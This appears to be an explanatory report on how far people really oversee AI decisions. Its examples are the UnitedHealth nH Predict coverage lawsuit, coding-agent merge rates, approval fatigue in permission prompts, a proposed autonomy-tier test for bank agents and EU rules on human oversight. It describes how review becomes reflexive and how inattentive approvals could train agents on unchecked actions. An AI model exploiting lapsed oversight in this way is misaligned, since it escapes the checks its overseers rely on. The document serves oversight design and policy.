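The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, is the lead plaintiff in the case, which began in November 2023. The court has dismissed several claims because federal law pre-empts them, leaving claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question is whether they did.

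The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions to a later stage. It requires the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, but not the tool's source code. The personnel documents are probably more useful than the code for interpreting an override rate, because they can show how disagreeing with the tool affected an employee's evaluations, pay or discipline.

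The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the company NaviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would have courts second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The judge agreed on 1 September, and three days later the company denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). The magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6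 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) to propose new deadlines.

### Merged code and permission prompts

Companies that use coding agents sometimes publish how much of the agents' work people accept. Stripe, a payments company, reports that each week, after human review, it merges more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) produced by agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). We can't calculate an approval rate from this count without knowing how many proposals the reviewers rejected. The rate would be about 96 per cent if there were 1,350 proposals, but about 26 per cent if there were 5,000.

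In He et al. (July 2026), the number of pull requests from 802 developers rose to 2.09 times the baseline, while the share merged and the share later reverted stayed flat. This is reassuring up to a point, since careless review of worse code should eventually lead to more reversions. But a mistake leads to a reversion only once somebody notices it. If total review time stayed the same, each pull request got less than half as much attention. Flat rates can't show whether reviewers found more time, worked faster without missing anything, or checked less.

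Coding agents also ask for permission while they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval rate of, say, 95 per cent would not by itself show fatigue, because a careful programmer should also accept nearly every request if nearly all of them are harmless. The approval rate for requests that the user should have refused would be more informative, but measuring it would probably require planting such requests.

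Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem can reinforce itself, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If a developer treats each click on "approve" as a sign that the agent acted well, clicks from people who weren't reading will train the agent to repeat actions that nobody checked. Their position paper warns of a plausible mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

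### Demoting an agent when people stop checking

In a working draft of September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose a way for banks to use these figures together. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. The draft sorts AI agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect. For example, a loan-origination agent fills in an application but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or reaches a defined hazard.

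A bank can't claim T2 just by putting an "approve" button in the software. The approval log has to show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If the log shows consistently reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3, whatever the settings require. The proposal names several kinds of evidence:

- **Approval latency:** how long reviewers take to approve.
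- **Edit and rejection rates:** how often they change or refuse a proposal.
- **Display:** whether the screen shows what the action will affect and what its consequences are.
- **Sampled review quality:** how good the review was in a sample of cases.
- **Habituation tests:** whether reviewers catch planted proposals that are materially wrong, which the system blocks before they can do any harm.

Combining the measures makes sense because each can detect problems that another misses. The loan officer, with a rejection rate of 8 per cent, and a colleague who accepts everything both get 80 loans right, but only the colleague's rate would look reflexive. Sampled review quality could show that half of the officer's rejections were mistakes. A low rejection rate might be appropriate for an agent that is nearly always right, and a habituation test could show whether its reviewers are still paying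 attention. Hsu and colleagues keep the results separate instead of averaging them, so a bank can't offset a failed habituation test with a good edit rate.

The weakness is that a bank would have a stake in the result. If T2 status depends on reviewers sometimes rejecting proposals, managers can encourage them to reject a few or, even more easily, to approve slowly. This would be NaviHealth's problem in reverse, with a reward for disagreement. An independent assessor could run the tests, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on autonomy must still include the bank's own approval logs. The definition of T2 also doesn't specify how quick or uniform approvals must be to count as reflexive. The paper doesn't test its proposal on a bank's logs.

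### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this means overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse it. These are mostly abilities, so an officer who never overrides a recommendation could still satisfy the article. But her power to override would mean much less if using it cost her a bonus.

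Article 14 sets no minimum override rate or minimum time per decision. Its only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving the agency's score. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is itself a decision under the data protection rules on solely automated decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores.

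The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". An approval rate wouldn't provide one, because it includes loans on which the officer had already reached the same decision alone. If the bank recorded her first judgments, the fact that she switched in 22 of 30 disagreements is better evidence of how strongly she drew on the advice.

American officials have taken a similar approach to nursing-home care. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. Hsu and colleagues point out that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 model-risk guidance for banks. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.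 These recommendations would not bind banks unless the government turned them into legislation.

A legal minimum for overrides would be easy to enforce, but it would have the same drawback as a minimum share of responsibility. To meet a 10 per cent minimum, the loan officer would have to reject two more recommendations, most likely correct ones, because 76 of the 92 she accepted were correct.
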